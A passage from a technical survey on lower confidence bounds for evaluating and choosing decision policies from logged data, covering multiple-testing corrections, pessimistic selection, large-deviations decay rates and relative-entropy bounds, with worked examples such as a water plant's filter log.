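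Using new test data means that each test has an error rate of about δ, as far as the bootstrap can be trusted. But the procedure has a new chance to make a mistake in every round. If the learned policy stays just below the old one for ten rounds, the probability that it passes at least once is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40% again. The total risk is close to 5% only if the policy quickly becomes clearly better or the procedure soon stops. An analyst can restore the level by sharing the 5% among the rounds, for example allowing 2.5% in the first, 1.25% in the second and half as much again in each later one. The same applies to *Daedalus*, whose guarantee is for each round. Over k rounds, the chance of accepting at least one bad policy can approach kδ. (Thomas and colleagues give the limit as 2δ, which is correct only for two rounds.)

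### Bounds that hold for every candidate at once

An analyst who wants to use the whole record for both purposes can instead make the bounds more cautious. Let L₁, …, L_K be lower bounds for K policies with values V₁, …, V_K, and let each bound fail with probability at most α. Whichever policy the analyst picks, the bound for that policy can fail only if at least one of the K bounds fails. The probability of this is at most the sum of the separate probabilities:

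P(the chosen policy's bound fails) ≤ P(V₁ < L₁) + … + P(V_K < L_K) ≤ Kα.

Setting α = δ/K, the Bonferroni correction, therefore keeps the overall failure rate at or below δ. It works regardless of how the errors are related or how the analyst chooses a policy, but the analyst must fix the list of K policies before anyone sees the data.

The table shows the effect of this when the estimates have normal errors and δ is 5%. The last column compares the amount of data needed with the amount a single policy would need for a margin of the same size.

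| Candidates | Failure rate without correction | Corrected margin, in standard errors | Data needed for the same margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.64 | 1 |
| 2 | 9.8% | 1.96 | 1.4 times |
| 10 | 40% | 2.58 | 2.5 times |
| 100 | 99.4% | 3.29 | 4 times |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 3.89 | 5.6 times |

(The uncorrected rates are for independent bounds and equally good policies.)

The margin grows slowly with the number of candidates because normal errors of several standard deviations are so rare. Going from one candidate to a thousand slightly more than doubles it. Splitting the data gives a narrower margin. Testing on four fifths of the record gives a margin equal to 1.84 standard errors on the whole record, which is less than the margin needed to correct for two policies. But the analyst must then find a good policy using the remaining fifth.

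For independent estimates, the Bonferroni correction is barely larger than necessary, and with ten equally good policies the highest corrected bound fails 4.9% of the time. The correction can be much larger than necessary when policies overlap. For the advertising website's 2^100 policies, it requires a margin of 11.7 standard errors, but in 95% of datasets the largest overestimate is less than about 7.0 standard errors, because all the estimates are built from the same 200 averages.

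At the water plant, lower bounds can cover infinitely many policies at once without being loosened. Suppose each policy runs a clean filter and replaces a clogged one with some fixed probability. The values of all these policies depend on the same unknown clogging rate p, and none of them rises when p does. An upper limit that p exceeds with probability at most 5% therefore gives a lower bound for every policy. These bounds can fail only if p exceeds that limit, so the chance that any of them fails is at most 5%. The failure rate depends on how many different ways the estimates can go wrong, rather than on how many policies there are.

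Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning with Confidence*, calculate a margin that takes this overlap into account. They estimate how the errors of the different policies are correlated and simulate many sets of errors with those correlations. In each set, they record the largest error among all the policies, measured in standard errors. The 95th percentile of these maxima, q, replaces 1.64 in the bound:

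L(π) = estimate of π − q × standard error of π.

If the errors are exactly normal with known standard errors and correlations, all the bounds hold simultaneously with 95% probability. In real applications, this guarantee is approximate and becomes more accurate as the data grow.

The same method works for infinite classes. In one of their examples, a government can divide a budget in any proportions among J social programmes. There are infinitely many possible allocations, but the estimates contain only J separate errors, and q is at most √J + √(2 ln(1/δ)). With eight programmes and δ = 5%, this limit is 5.3, and the simulated q was about 3.2.

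Theorists often measure the size of a class of policies that respond to individual circumstances by its Natarajan dimension. This is the largest number of situations for which we can pick two different actions per situation and find a policy in the class that makes each possible combination of choices. The website's policies have dimension 100. Rules of the form "show the second advertisement to visitors above a certain age" have dimension 1, even though there are infinitely many possible age cutoffs.

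Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Policy learning "without" overlap*, use this dimension to prove a bound that holds at every sample size for one-step decisions with rewards between 0 and 1. If N is the dimension, A the number of actions and T the number of observations, the margin is β times a measure of the estimate's spread, where

β ≥ 10 √( 2( N ln(TA²) + ln(16/δ) ) ).

All the bounds then hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ, if the analyst knows the behaviour policy. The constants make the bounds extremely conservative. For the age rule, with 10,000 observations and a behaviour policy that chose between the two advertisements by tossing a coin, the spread is about 0.014 and β is 57, which gives a margin of 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. A normal approximation for one fixed policy would give a margin of at most about 0.02. The theorem is useful for showing how the amount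 of data required grows with the complexity of the class, but it is of little use for certifying a policy.

A further approach charges more for some policies than for others. Aouali, Brunel and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Smoothing for Off-Policy Learning*, derive a bound of this kind that holds for all policies at once. They use the PAC-Bayes framework, in which the margin depends on how far the learned policy has moved from a reference policy chosen before seeing the data. For rewards between 0 and 1 that the analyst observes directly, without importance weights, a classical margin of this type is

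√( ( D + ln(2√n/δ) ) / 2n ),

where D is the relative entropy between the learned policy and the reference, both treated as random draws from a set of fixed decision rules.

Suppose the reference policy for the website tosses a coin for every kind of visitor. A policy that commits to one advertisement for each of the 100 kinds has D = 100 ln 2 ≈ 69, and with n = 10,000 its margin is 0.062. A policy that commits for only five kinds and tosses a coin for the rest has D = 3.5 and a margin of 0.024. The analyst may use the data to choose which five. A learned policy can therefore get a better bound by departing from the reference only where the evidence is strong.

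### Choosing by the lower bound

Many methods choose the policy with the highest lower bound instead of the highest estimate. This approach, called pessimism, helps when the data covers some policies much better than others, because it avoids policies that look good only due to noisy estimates.

Suppose one well-covered policy has a true value of 0.50 and a standard error of 0.01, and nine poorly covered policies each have a true value of 0.40 and a standard error of 0.20. The estimation errors are normal and independent. The table compares three ways of choosing a policy and reporting a bound.

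| Choice and reported bound | Picks the best policy | Reported bound fails |
|---|---|---|
| Highest estimate, ordinary 5% bound | 4% | 37% |
| Highest ordinary 5% bound | 84% | 21% |
| Highest bound corrected for ten policies | 99% | 2% |

Choosing by the ordinary bound greatly improves the choice and nearly halves the failure rate, but the rate is still four times the nominal level, which only the wider margin guarantees. The remaining failures occur mostly when one of the nine poor policies has an estimate so high by chance that its lower bound is the highest. If all ten policies had the same standard error, ranking them by lower bound would give the same order as ranking them by estimate, so choosing by the bound would not help.

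When the bounds do hold for all candidates together, a simple argument shows why choosing by them is a good idea. Let R(π) be the margin for policy π, and suppose every estimate is within its margin of the truth. Write π̂ for the chosen policy and π* for the best one. Jin and colleagues reason that

V(π̂) ≥ L(π̂) ≥ L(π*) ≥ V(π*) − 2R(π*).

The first step holds because the bound for π̂ is valid, and the second because π̂ has the highest bound. The last holds because the estimate of π*'s value is at most R(π*) too low, and the bound subtracts another R(π*). The loss from choosing the wrong policy is therefore at most twice the margin of the best policy, however poorly the record covers the other policies.

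By contrast, the usual guarantees for picking the highest estimate depend on the worst-covered policy in the class. Jin and colleagues also prove that, when only the best policy's coverage is guaranteed, no method's worst-case loss can be much lower than theirs, ignoring logarithmic factors. In practice they choose β by cross-validation, because the best value may depend on the problem and because the theoretical value requires calculating the Natarajan dimension. Cross-validation may produce better policies, but the theorem's guarantee no longer applies to the resulting lower bound.

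Chernozhukov and colleagues keep the margin that makes their bounds valid and choose the policy with the highest bound. They apply the method to published estimates of the benefit of American social programmes per dollar of net government spending. Among eight programmes for people over 25, a programme of comprehensive support services has the highest estimate, 1.39 dollars, but its standard error is 1.11. If it received the whole budget, the lower bound on the benefit would be −2.14. Their method instead puts 97% of the budget into Medicaid for single adults, where the estimate is 1.16 and the standard error is 0.04. This allocation raises the lower bound to 1.04 and reduces the estimated benefit only to 1.17.

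For programmes aimed at younger people, the method divides the money almost equally between a preschool programme (Head Start) and a college grant. Head Start alone has a higher estimate than the mixture, 1.84 against 1.64, but splitting the money raises the lower bound from 0.48 to 0.76 because the errors in the two programmes' estimates partly cancel. These bounds allow only for sampling error, so the true failure rate could be higher if the original studies measured the benefits wrongly.

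Choosing by the lower bound can also lead to a worse policy than choosing by the estimate. Chernozhukov and colleagues simulated choices among 625 ways of assigning savings schemes to people in Kenya, using estimates from a field experiment as the true values. The best policy had the least precise estimate. Choosing by the lower bound lost an average of 28% of the best policy's value, compared with 16% for choosing by the estimate. But it gave a higher reported bound, on average 45% below the best policy's value instead of 54%. In a simulation based on an experiment about alcohol and work in India, choosing by the lower bound reduced the average loss from 1.4% to 0.8%. The simulations used normal errors with known standard errors, so the bounds had the right failure rate by construction, and the results compare only the quality of the choice and the height of the bound.

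### When no policy can be certified

Sometimes all the corrected bounds are too low to justify a change. Bastani, Bastani and Chen (2026), in *A Hierarchy of Policy Learning Problems*, study algorithms that may decline to answer. They call an algorithm valid if it gives a wrong answer with probability at most δ, and they do not count declining as an error. The algorithm of Thomas and colleagues can return "No Solution Found", which also does not count as an error.

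A 5% limit on the chance of approving a worse policy doesn't mean that 95% of approved policies are improvements. Suppose 90% of the candidates a company tests are slightly worse than its current policy, and each of these passes with probability 5%. The other 10% are real improvements and pass half the time. Then 4.5% of all tests approve a worse policy and 5% approve a better one. The error rate is below 5%, but almost half of the approved policies are worse than the one they replace, so the bounds on approved policies fail far more often than the nominal level suggests.

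Bastani and colleagues consider treatments that may help some types of people and harm others. An improving policy must do better than both treating everyone and treating no one. Their algorithm looks for at least one type that the treatment clearly helps and at least one that it clearly harms. Because it checks every type, it corrects for the number of types. With 100 types and δ = 5%, an effect must exceed about four standard errors to count as clear.

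They also test whether an improving policy exists without identifying one. Many weak signals can together be strong evidence that the treatment helps some types, even if no single type stands out. For a specially constructed family of problems with many types, their test needs only one observation per type and treatment. Methods that must identify an improving policy, and that always treat the types with the strongest evidence of benefit first, need more and more observations per type as the number of types grows. A positive test result could justify collecting more data, but it does not provide a lower bound for any learned policy.

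## How fast does the disappointment probability fall as data grow?

With more data, an analyst can keep the bound at the same distance below the estimate, which makes failures rarer, or move it closer to the estimate, which makes the bound more informative. An analyst can also do some of each, but can't get the full benefit of both.

### Fixed and shrinking margins

Suppose the estimate of a policy's value has a normal error with mean zero and standard deviation σ/√T, where T is the number of observations and σ is the standard deviation of a single one. The analyst subtracts a fixed offset c. The policy disappoints whenever the estimate is more than c too high, which has probability

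P(V < L) = Φ(−c√T / σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For large z, Φ(−z) is close to exp(−z²/2) / (z√(2π)). The denominator grows too slowly to affect the decay rate, which is therefore

r = c² / (2σ²).

The table compares a fixed offset of 0.1 with a margin of 1/√T, for σ = 1.

| Observations (T) | Failure with fixed offset 0.1 | Size of the margin 1/√T | Failure with margin 1/√T |
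|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16% | 0.1 | 16% |
| 400 | 2.3% | 0.05 | 16% |
| 1,600 | 0.003% | 0.025 | 16% |

The fixed offset equals one standard error at T = 100, two at 400 and four at 1,600, so failures soon become extremely rare. The shrinking margin always equals one standard error, so its failure probability stays constant while the bound converges to the true value. A margin of 1.64σ/√T shrinks at the same rate and keeps the failure probability at 5%.

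Ganguly and Sutter point out in *Optimal Confidence Intervals via Moderate Deviations Theory* (2023) that any fixed offset above zero makes the failure probability go to zero as data grow. They object that the bound then no longer converges to V, and that it isn't clear how large the offset should be.

The decay rate gives a rough answer to the second objection. Van Parys and colleagues note that reducing the disappointment probability to β takes about log(1/β)/r observations. For the offset in the table, r = 0.005, so each tenfold reduction in β takes about 460 more observations. For β = one in a million, this rule gives about 2,760 observations, while the exact normal formula gives 2,260. For β = 5%, it gives 600 instead of 271, because the denominator it ignores matters more when failures are common.

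Turning the formula around shows what a decay rate costs. To obtain a rate r, the analyst must keep the bound below the estimate by

c = σ√(2r).

T does not appear in this expression, so the gap does not shrink as data grow. With σ = 1 and r = 0.01, the bound must stay 0.141 below the estimate after 100 observations and after a million, when the standard error is only 0.001. The gap grows with the square root of r, so doubling the gap quadruples the rate. For small r, Van Parys and colleagues find the same gap in a bound they build from relative entropy, with the standard deviation of the observed data in place of σ. A record with less variable rewards therefore gives a higher bound for the same rate.

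A constant 5% failure probability may be enough for a single decision. But if a company recomputes its bound after every new observation and keeps acting on it, a bound with a constant level will be too high infinitely often. A larger margin, σ√(4 log T / T), prevents this. With normal errors, the bound then fails at sample size T with probability at most 1/(2T²), and these probabilities add up to only 0.5% for all T from 100 onwards. The company can therefore be 99.5% sure in advance that the bound will never fail after the first 99 observations. This margin is 2.6 times the 5% margin at T = 100 and 3.7 times at T = 10,000, but it still shrinks to zero as T grows.

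### Sanov's theorem

Real errors are only approximately normal, and the approximation is least reliable for the large errors that cause rare failures. Large-deviations theory, which studies how quickly the probabilities of rare events shrink, gives the rate without this approximation. Its central result here is Sanov's theorem, whose simplest form applies to independent observations with finitely many possible outcomes.

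Write P(i) for the true probability of outcome i and P′(i) for the share of observations in which it occurred. The relative entropy of the observed frequencies with respect to the true model is

I(P′, P) = Σᵢ P′(i) log( P′(i) / P(i) ).

Relative entropy is zero when the observed frequencies match the true probabilities and grows as they move apart. By Sanov's theorem, apart from some irregular cases, the probability of observing frequencies that make the bound exceed V shrinks like exp(−rT), where r is the smallest relative entropy among those frequencies. The decay rate therefore depends on the least unusual data that would make the bound fail.

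The water plant, for example, computes its lower bound by subtracting 0.05 from the plug-in estimate 1/(1 + p̂). If the true clogging rate is p = 0.2, the bound is too high when the observed frequency p̂ is below 0.132. Any particular log of 100 clean days with 13 cloggings has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸. There are about 7 × 10¹⁵ such logs, each with the cloggings on different days, so 13 cloggings occur in 2.2% of datasets.

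In longer logs with the same share of cloggings, the probability of each log falls exponentially and the number of logs rises exponentially. The fall is faster, and the difference between the two rates is exactly the relative entropy

I(p̂, p) = p̂ log(p̂/p) + (1 − p̂) log( (1 − p̂)/(1 − p) ).

All the other failing frequencies are further from 0.2, so their relative entropies are larger. A log of n clean days has only n + 1 possible clogging frequencies, and adding up so few probabilities cannot change an exponential rate. The failure probability as a whole therefore shrinks at the rate of the closest failing frequency, which is 0.016 per clean day. (The rate per recorded day is lower, because days that begin with a clogged filter say nothing about p.)

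The next table compares the normal formula with Sanov's theorem for several offsets. The error from a single clean day has a σ of about 0.278.

| Offset | Clogging frequencies that cause failure | Rate from the normal formula | Rate from Sanov's theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | below 0.132 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 0.10 | below 0.071 | 0.065 | 0.065 |
| 0.15 | below 0.017 | 0.146 | 0.161 |
| 0.17 | none | 0.187 | infinite |

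For small offsets the two agree, because relative entropy is almost quadratic when the observed frequency is close to the true one:

I(p̂, p) ≈ (p̂ − p)² / (2p(1 − p)).

This is also the exponent of a normal distribution. The normal approximation gets worse as the offset grows. It fails completely at an offset of 0.17, because the plug-in estimate cannot exceed 1, so the bound cannot exceed 0.83, which is below the true value of 0.833.

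The rate also depends on the unknown p. If p were 0.5, an offset of 0.05 would give a rate of 0.022. The plant can guarantee only the slowest rate over all possible values of p, which is about 0.0156 and occurs when p is near 0.25.

### Three regimes

An analyst may want failures to become rarer without insisting on an exponential rate. In *Learning and Decision-Making with Data*, Bennouna and Van Parys (2021) let the analyst choose any sequence a_T that grows without limit. They require the failure probability to fall at least as fast as exp(−a_T), up to smaller terms in the exponent, whatever the true model. Among the bounds that satisfy this, they look for the one closest to the plug-in estimate in large samples. They assume independent observations with finitely many outcomes, and consider only bounds that vary smoothly with the observed frequencies. The form of the best bound depends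 on whether a_T grows more slowly than T, in proportion to T, or faster than T.

- If a_T grows more slowly than T, the best bound subtracts a variance penalty from the plug-in estimate. The penalty is √(2a_T/T) times the standard deviation of the observed rewards.
- If a_T is close to rT, the best bound is the lowest value that the policy has under any model P with I(P′, P) ≤ r, where P′ stands for the observed frequencies.
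- If a_T grows faster than T, the best bound is the lowest reward that any outcome could bring. It ignores the data.

For example, suppose a website shows an advertisement to T visitors, each click earns 1, and 10% of them click. The table gives the best lower bound on the true click rate for one choice of a_T from each regime.

| Visitors (T) | a_T = √(T/10) | a_T = T/100 | a_T = T² |
|---|---|---|---|
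| 1,000 | 0.058 | 0.063 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 0.087 | 0.063 | 0 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.096 | 0.063 | 0 |

At 1,000 visitors, the first two columns correspond to a_T = 10. With more visitors, the variance-penalised bound rises towards 0.1, while the other two stay constant.

The last column is zero because the probability of a log shrinks no faster than exponentially in T. If the true click rate were 4%, the probability that about 10% of visitors click would be roughly exp(−0.034T). A bound above 0.04 for such a log would fail at least that often, far more than exp(−T²) allows. The same reasoning rules out every bound above zero, since even a tiny true click rate could produce the log with a probability that shrinks only exponentially.

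In the middle column, the reasoning excludes fewer bounds. A true click rate of 4% no longer restricts the bound, because it would produce a log with 10% clicks less often than exp(−0.01T). A true rate of 7% would produce such a log with probability about exp(−0.006T), which is too often, so the bound must be below 0.07. The limit is 0.063, where the relative entropy equals 0.01. It doesn't rise with more visitors, because the bound still has to allow for the same true rates.

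Van Parys and colleagues found that the best bound for an exponential rate doesn't converge to the true value. But they considered only bounds that depend on the observed frequencies and not separately on T, so a bound that became less cautious as T grew might have done better. Bennouna and Van Parys include bounds that depend on T, and show that no well-behaved bound can guarantee an exponential rate for every model and still converge to the true value.

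Bennouna and Van Parys show that the best bound must converge when a_T grows more slowly than T. A constant gap would make failures exponentially rare, which is rarer than the analyst required, so the bound could be higher and still meet the requirement. In the normal example with σ = 1, a margin of 0.1 × (100/T)^(1/4) starts at 0.1 for 100 observations and halves every time T grows sixteenfold. The failure probability is 16% at T = 100, 2.3% at 1,600 and 0.003% at 25,600. The fixed offset reaches the same probabilities at 100, 400 and 1,600 observations, but its gap stays at 0.1.

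The variance penalty comes from the same idea as the relative-entropy set. The bound must now allow for models within a relative entropy of about a_T/T, which shrinks to zero. At such short distances, relative entropy is almost quadratic, so the lowest value over these models is about the estimate minus √(2a_T/T) standard deviations.

The approximation is not accurate enough to guarantee the promised exponential rate. If every visitor clicks, the observed variance is zero and the variance-penalised bound is 1. When the true click rate is 0.995, this happens with probability 0.995^T, or about exp(−0.005T), which exceeds the promised limit of exp(−0.01T). The relative-entropy bound for the same log is exp(−0.01) = 0.990, which is below the true rate. The plant's t bound failed for the same reason on trials scored as losses.

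With the weaker promise a_T = √(T/10), a log in which everyone clicks becomes rare enough once there are about 4,000 visitors. But if the true click rate is 0.9999, this takes about ten million visitors. The promise eventually holds for every model, but the amount of data needed may vary widely between models.

The empirical Bernstein inequality contains the same variance penalty. At nominal level δ = 2exp(−a), the main part of its margin is s√(2a/n), where s is the standard deviation and n is the number of episodes. The inequality also subtracts about 7ba/(3n), where b is the largest possible return, to make the guarantee valid at every sample size. This extra term becomes negligible next to the variance penalty if a grows more slowly than n, but not if a grows in proportion to n.

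### Rarer failures and a converging bound

Moderate deviations are errors much larger than the typical σ/√T that still shrink to zero. Bennouna and Van Parys use a theorem about such errors to prove their result on the variance penalty. Ganguly and Sutter extend the approach to many other estimators and to observations that depend on one another. Dependence matters for policies because the state on one day usually influences the state on the next. Ganguly and Sutter name off-policy evaluation, which estimates one policy's value from another policy's data, as a possible use.

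Ganguly and Sutter construct two-sided intervals whose failure probability falls like exp(−r·b_T), where b_T grows without limit but more slowly than T. The width shrinks like √(b_T/T). They also prove that, in large samples, no interval based on the same estimator and with the same accuracy is narrower to leading order.

One of the paper's examples is a randomly fluctuating quantity that is constantly pulled back towards zero. The aim is to estimate its long-run variance, which is 2.5, from a single record of length T. The example uses r = 0.01 and b_T = T^(5/11). The table shows the effect of this choice, using a normal approximation for the failure probability.

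| Length of record (T) | Interval extends either side by | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.17 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 0.048 | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.026 | 0.1% |

Both columns improve as the data grow, but slowly. With a million units of data, an ordinary 95% interval would extend 0.016 either side, so cutting the failure rate from 5% to 0.1% makes the interval about two thirds wider. The short record suggests that a guarantee about the limit can be of very little use for the data at hand.

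Ganguly and Sutter show that, in this example, their interval has the same width, to leading order, as the usual normal interval with its 5% level replaced by exp(−r·b_T). The main advantage of their interval here is the proof, from moderate-deviations theory, that the very small failure probabilities shrink as intended. The central limit theorem cannot provide that proof because it describes typical errors at a fixed level. With 400 clean days, the plant's nominal 5% rule failed 5.7% of the time. An error of 0.7 percentage points hardly matters at that level, but it would be seventy times a target failure probability of 0.01%.

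Ganguly and Sutter's intervals are for a fixed quantity, such as the value of a given policy, and not for the value of a policy that the analyst picks after seeing the data.

### The effect of selection on the rate

Choosing among several policies has less effect on an exponentially decaying failure probability than on a constant one. Suppose the analyst fixes K candidates in advance, and the bound for each fails with probability at most exp(−rT). As in the Bonferroni correction, adding up the K probabilities gives

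P(the chosen policy's bound fails) ≤ K exp(−rT) = exp(−rT + log K).

The decay rate is still r, because log K does not grow with T. The analyst needs about log(K)/r more observations to compensate for the factor K.

The next table applies this to the fixed offset of 0.1 with σ = 1, for which r = 0.005. A single policy fails 2.3% of the time at T = 400. The last column gives the number of additional observations needed to keep the sum of the K failure probabilities at 2.3%, calculated from the exact normal probabilities.

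| Candidates (K) | Extra observations from log(K)/r | Extra observations from the normal formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 461 | 405 |
| 100 | 921 | 829 |
| 1,000 | 1,382 | 1,263 |

With a margin of 1.64σ/√T, the disappointment probability would not fall as data grow, because the margin shrinks at the same rate as the estimation error. If an analyst chose the policy with the highest estimate from ten equally good policies with independent errors, it would fall short of its lower bound 40% of the time at every T. Correcting for selection therefore requires a wider margin when the bounds have a constant confidence level, whereas more data is enough when the margin is a fixed offset.

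Candidates that are worse than the best one by more than the offset matter even less, and in the long run they have almost no effect on the failure rate. Suppose all the errors are independent with σ = 1, and one candidate's true value is 0.3 below the best. If the analyst picks the policy with the highest estimate, this candidate can disappoint only if its estimate exceeds the best policy's, which requires their errors to differ by at least 0.3. The probability of this decays at a rate of 0.0225, compared with 0.005 for the best policy's own failures.

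If every policy has the same offset, doubling one policy's σ divides its decay rate by four, so the policy with the poorest coverage in the data may determine the rate for the whole selection. If that policy's σ is 2 instead of 1, the guaranteed rate falls from 0.005 to 0.00125, and the analyst needs roughly four times as much data to reach a given small failure probability.

The argument also requires that the list of candidates doesn't grow too fast. If K doubles with every 100 new observations, log K grows by about 0.0069 per observation. This is more than the 0.005 that the offset provides, so K exp(−rT) increases with T and the guarantee disappears. (The actual failure rate may still fall if the candidates share their errors.)

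With a relative-entropy set, as with the upper limit on the plant's clogging rate, we don't need to count policies. Every bound holds if the set contains the true model, so a bound can fail only if the relative entropy between the observed frequencies and the true model exceeds r. By Sanov's theorem, this probability decays exponentially at rate r. Van Parys and colleagues use this argument to show that the chosen policy has the same guaranteed rate as a fixed one, even when it is chosen from infinitely many. At moderate T, however, a factor that depends on the number of possible outcomes can make the guarantee much weaker than exp(−rT) suggests.

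Bennouna and Van Parys show that in large samples, an analyst can't be less cautious by guaranteeing only the bound for the chosen policy (the one with the highest bound) instead of the bounds for all policies. The same three forms remain the best, although for the variance penalty their proof assumes a single best policy.

If several policies are equally good, an analyst who chooses by the variance-penalised bound will, as data grow, almost always choose the one with the least variable reward. Suppose one advertisement earns 1 from 10% of visitors and another earns 0.2 from 50%. Both are worth 0.1 per visitor, but the standard deviations are 0.3 and 0.1. The analyst will almost always end up with the second advertisement, and its bound will be a third as far below the true value as the first one's.

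## Which bound is least cautious for a given decay rate?

Many bounds can have the same decay rate r, and some lie further below the estimate than others. Van Parys and colleagues found that, for independent observations, one of these bounds is the highest for every possible dataset. An analyst who used any other would be reporting a lower number than the rate requires. Later work extends the result to a single long record of a policy in operation, like the water plant's log.

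### Independent observations

Suppose each observation has one of finitely many outcomes. Let P′ stand for the observed frequencies and V(P) for the value that the policy would have if P were the true model. Van Parys and colleagues consider every bound that is a continuous function of P′ and has a decay rate of at least r under every model. They count one bound as better than another only if it is at least as high for every P′. Under such a strict comparison there is usually no winner, because one bound may be higher for some datasets and a second bound for the rest. Here there is exactly one, the lowest value among all models within relative entropy r of the observed frequencies:

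L_r(P′) = min { V(P) : I(P′, P) ≤ r }.

The proof shows that the least cautious bound is a worst case over a set of models, a form the problem did not require. The radius of the set is the decay rate, whereas earlier work usually chose the radius so that the set contained the true model with some fixed probability, such as 95%.

For example, suppose 70% of trials succeed, a success earns 1 and the analyst wants r = 0.03. The bound is the success rate p below 0.7 that solves

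0.7 log(0.7/p) + 0.3 log(0.3/(1 − p)) = 0.03,

which is p = 0.581.

A bound of 0.59 would fail too often if the true success rate were 0.585, because logs with about 70% successes would then have a probability of roughly exp(−0.0283T). If the bound did not have to be continuous, an analyst could raise it at a frequency such as 1/√2 without changing the failure rate, because the success frequency in a log of T trials is always a multiple of 1/T.

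### The order of the arguments

Relative entropy is not symmetric, so I(P′, P) and I(P, P′) give different sets of models. Van Parys and colleagues note that most earlier work put the candidate model first and the observed frequencies second. The table compares the two versions and the variance penalty for r = 0.03.

| Observed success rate | Optimal bound | Arguments swapped | Variance penalty |
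|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.379 | 0.378 | 0.378 |
| 0.70 | 0.581 | 0.584 | 0.588 |
| 0.95 | 0.878 | 0.888 | 0.897 |
| 1.00 | 0.970 | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, the two alternatives are slightly lower than they need to be. In the other rows they are too high, so for some true success rates their failure probability shrinks more slowly than exp(−0.03T).

The last row shows the main problem with the swapped version. I(P, P′) is infinite whenever P gives some probability to an outcome absent from the data, so the swapped set excludes every such model, even though a possible outcome can easily be missing from a finite log. I(P′, P) is infinite only when P gives zero probability to an outcome that did occur, and such a model cannot be correct.

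Outcomes missing from the log matter most when their values are very low. Suppose a trial can also end in a disaster, with value −5, and the log contains 70% successes, 30% ordinary failures and no disasters. The swapped bound is still 0.584. The optimal bound falls to 0.513, because disasters have probability 2.6% in its worst model. If disasters happened 2.1% of the time, and 70% of the other trials succeeded, the true value would be 0.580. A log of T trials would then contain no disasters with probability 0.979^T, or about exp(−0.021T), and the swapped bound would typically be too high for such a log. Its decay rate is therefore at most 0.021 instead of 0.03.

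With the arguments in the right order, the set always includes models in which the probability of disaster is as high as 1 − exp(−r), or about 3% here, however long the log is and even if it contains no disasters.

### Data that depend on one another

Sutter, Van Parys and Kuhn (2021), in *A General Framework for Optimal Data-Driven Optimization*, extended the result to many kinds of dependent data. They assume the analyst knows the general form of the process but not its parameters, and can condense the data into a summary of fixed size. For a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one, the summary records how often each transition between states occurs.

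The summary must also satisfy a large-deviations principle, meaning that the probability of an unusual summary decays at a rate given by a function of the summary and the parameters. In Sanov's theorem, this function is relative entropy. The optimal bound is again a worst case, over all parameters for which the function is at most r. The result covers Markov chains and some autoregressive processes (in which each value is a weighted sum of earlier values plus noise).

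Sutter and colleagues also allow bounds that use the data in other ways or depend on T, provided that they converge as T grows. For a large class of processes, they show that condensing the data does not make the best bound any worse. This comparison is weaker, however, because the best bound here is the one with the highest limit, which may not be the highest at each T.

They illustrate the gain with a newspaper seller who buys papers for 5, sells them for 7 and faces daily demand between 1 and 11. In simulations with 10,000 datasets per setting, they compared relative-entropy sets with two other kinds of uncertainty set and with a constant penalty. For any given decay rate, relative entropy gave the most favourable prediction of the seller's result.

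### A single record from an unknown policy

In offline reinforcement learning, the record also comes from a different policy, and the analyst may not know that policy's action probabilities. Li and colleagues solve both problems for systems with finitely many states and actions, using one unbroken record s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …, s_T, a_T.

They summarize the record in a table F̂, where F̂(s, a, s′) is the share of days on which the operator took action a in state s and found state s′ the next morning. They also count an imaginary step from the last day back to the first, so that each state has equal numbers of arrivals and departures. Here is the table for a typical 300-day log from the water plant.

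| Morning | Action | Next morning | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Run | Clean | 80 |
| Clean | Run | Clogged | 20 |
| Clogged | Run | Clogged | 180 |
| Clogged | Replace | Clean | 20 |

Any true model has a table of the same kind, F, which contains the long-run shares under the behaviour policy. These shares determine both the behaviour policy and the transition probabilities. The analyst calculates the value of the evaluation policy from a table as follows.

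1. Divide the entries to find the transition probabilities. A clean filter clogged on 20 of 100 days, and replacing a clogged filter worked on 20 of 20.
2. Combine these probabilities with the actions of the evaluation policy, ignoring those of the behaviour policy.
3. Calculate how often each state and action would occur in the long run, and average the rewards accordingly.

For immediate replacement, the filter is clean on five sixths of days and the value is 0.833. V_π(F) denotes the result of applying these steps to a table F when the evaluation policy is π. The plug-in estimate is V_π(F̂), and the true value is the result for the true table.

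The next ingredient is a measure of how improbable an observed table is under a given model. Let F(a, s′ | s) be the share of visits to state s on which the operator takes action a and then finds s′. Li and colleagues define the conditional relative entropy as

D(F̂, F) = Σ F̂(s, a, s′) log( F̂(a, s′ | s) / F(a, s′ | s) ),

where the sum runs over all combinations of s, a and s′. It equals the ordinary relative entropy between the two tables minus the relative entropy between their shares of days in each state. The subtraction is necessary because those shares are a consequence of the individual steps, and counting them separately would make unusual records look too improbable.

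The difference can be large. Under the plant's behaviour policy, the filter is clean on a third of mornings in the long run. If the mornings were independent, the probability that the filter is clean on half the mornings in a log would decay at a rate of 0.059 per day. But the filter tends to stay clean or clogged from one morning to the next, so long runs of either are common and the rate is only 0.010.

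### The robust bound

The lower bound of Li and colleagues has the same form as before:

L_r(F̂) = min { V_π(F) : D(F̂, F) ≤ r }.

To see what this set contains, we can split D(F̂, F) into two sums. The first compares the recorded actions with the model's behaviour policy, and the second compares the recorded transitions with the model's transition probabilities. The value of the evaluation policy does not depend on the behaviour policy. When searching for the worst case, we can therefore choose a model whose behaviour policy matches the recorded actions exactly, which makes the first sum zero. What remains is a condition on the transition probabilities Q:

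Σ ŵ(s, a) · I( Q̂(·|s, a), Q(·|s, a) ) ≤ r,

where ŵ(s, a) is the share of recorded days with action a in state s, and Q̂ contains the observed transition frequencies. The analyst can calculate all of this without knowing the behaviour policy, whereas importance sampling needs its action probabilities.

We can think of r as the total amount by which an opponent may change the model to make it worse. Changing the transition probabilities for a common state and action uses up much of r, because ŵ is large. The same change uses little of r for a rare state and action, and none for an action that the record does not contain. The bound is therefore more cautious about policies that rely on poorly covered actions. It is also defined for short records that lack some action, where the plug-in estimate may not exist.

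At the plant, a third of the recorded days begin with a clean filter and a fifteenth are replacement days. Suppose the clogging rate is p and a replacement fails with probability q. The condition becomes

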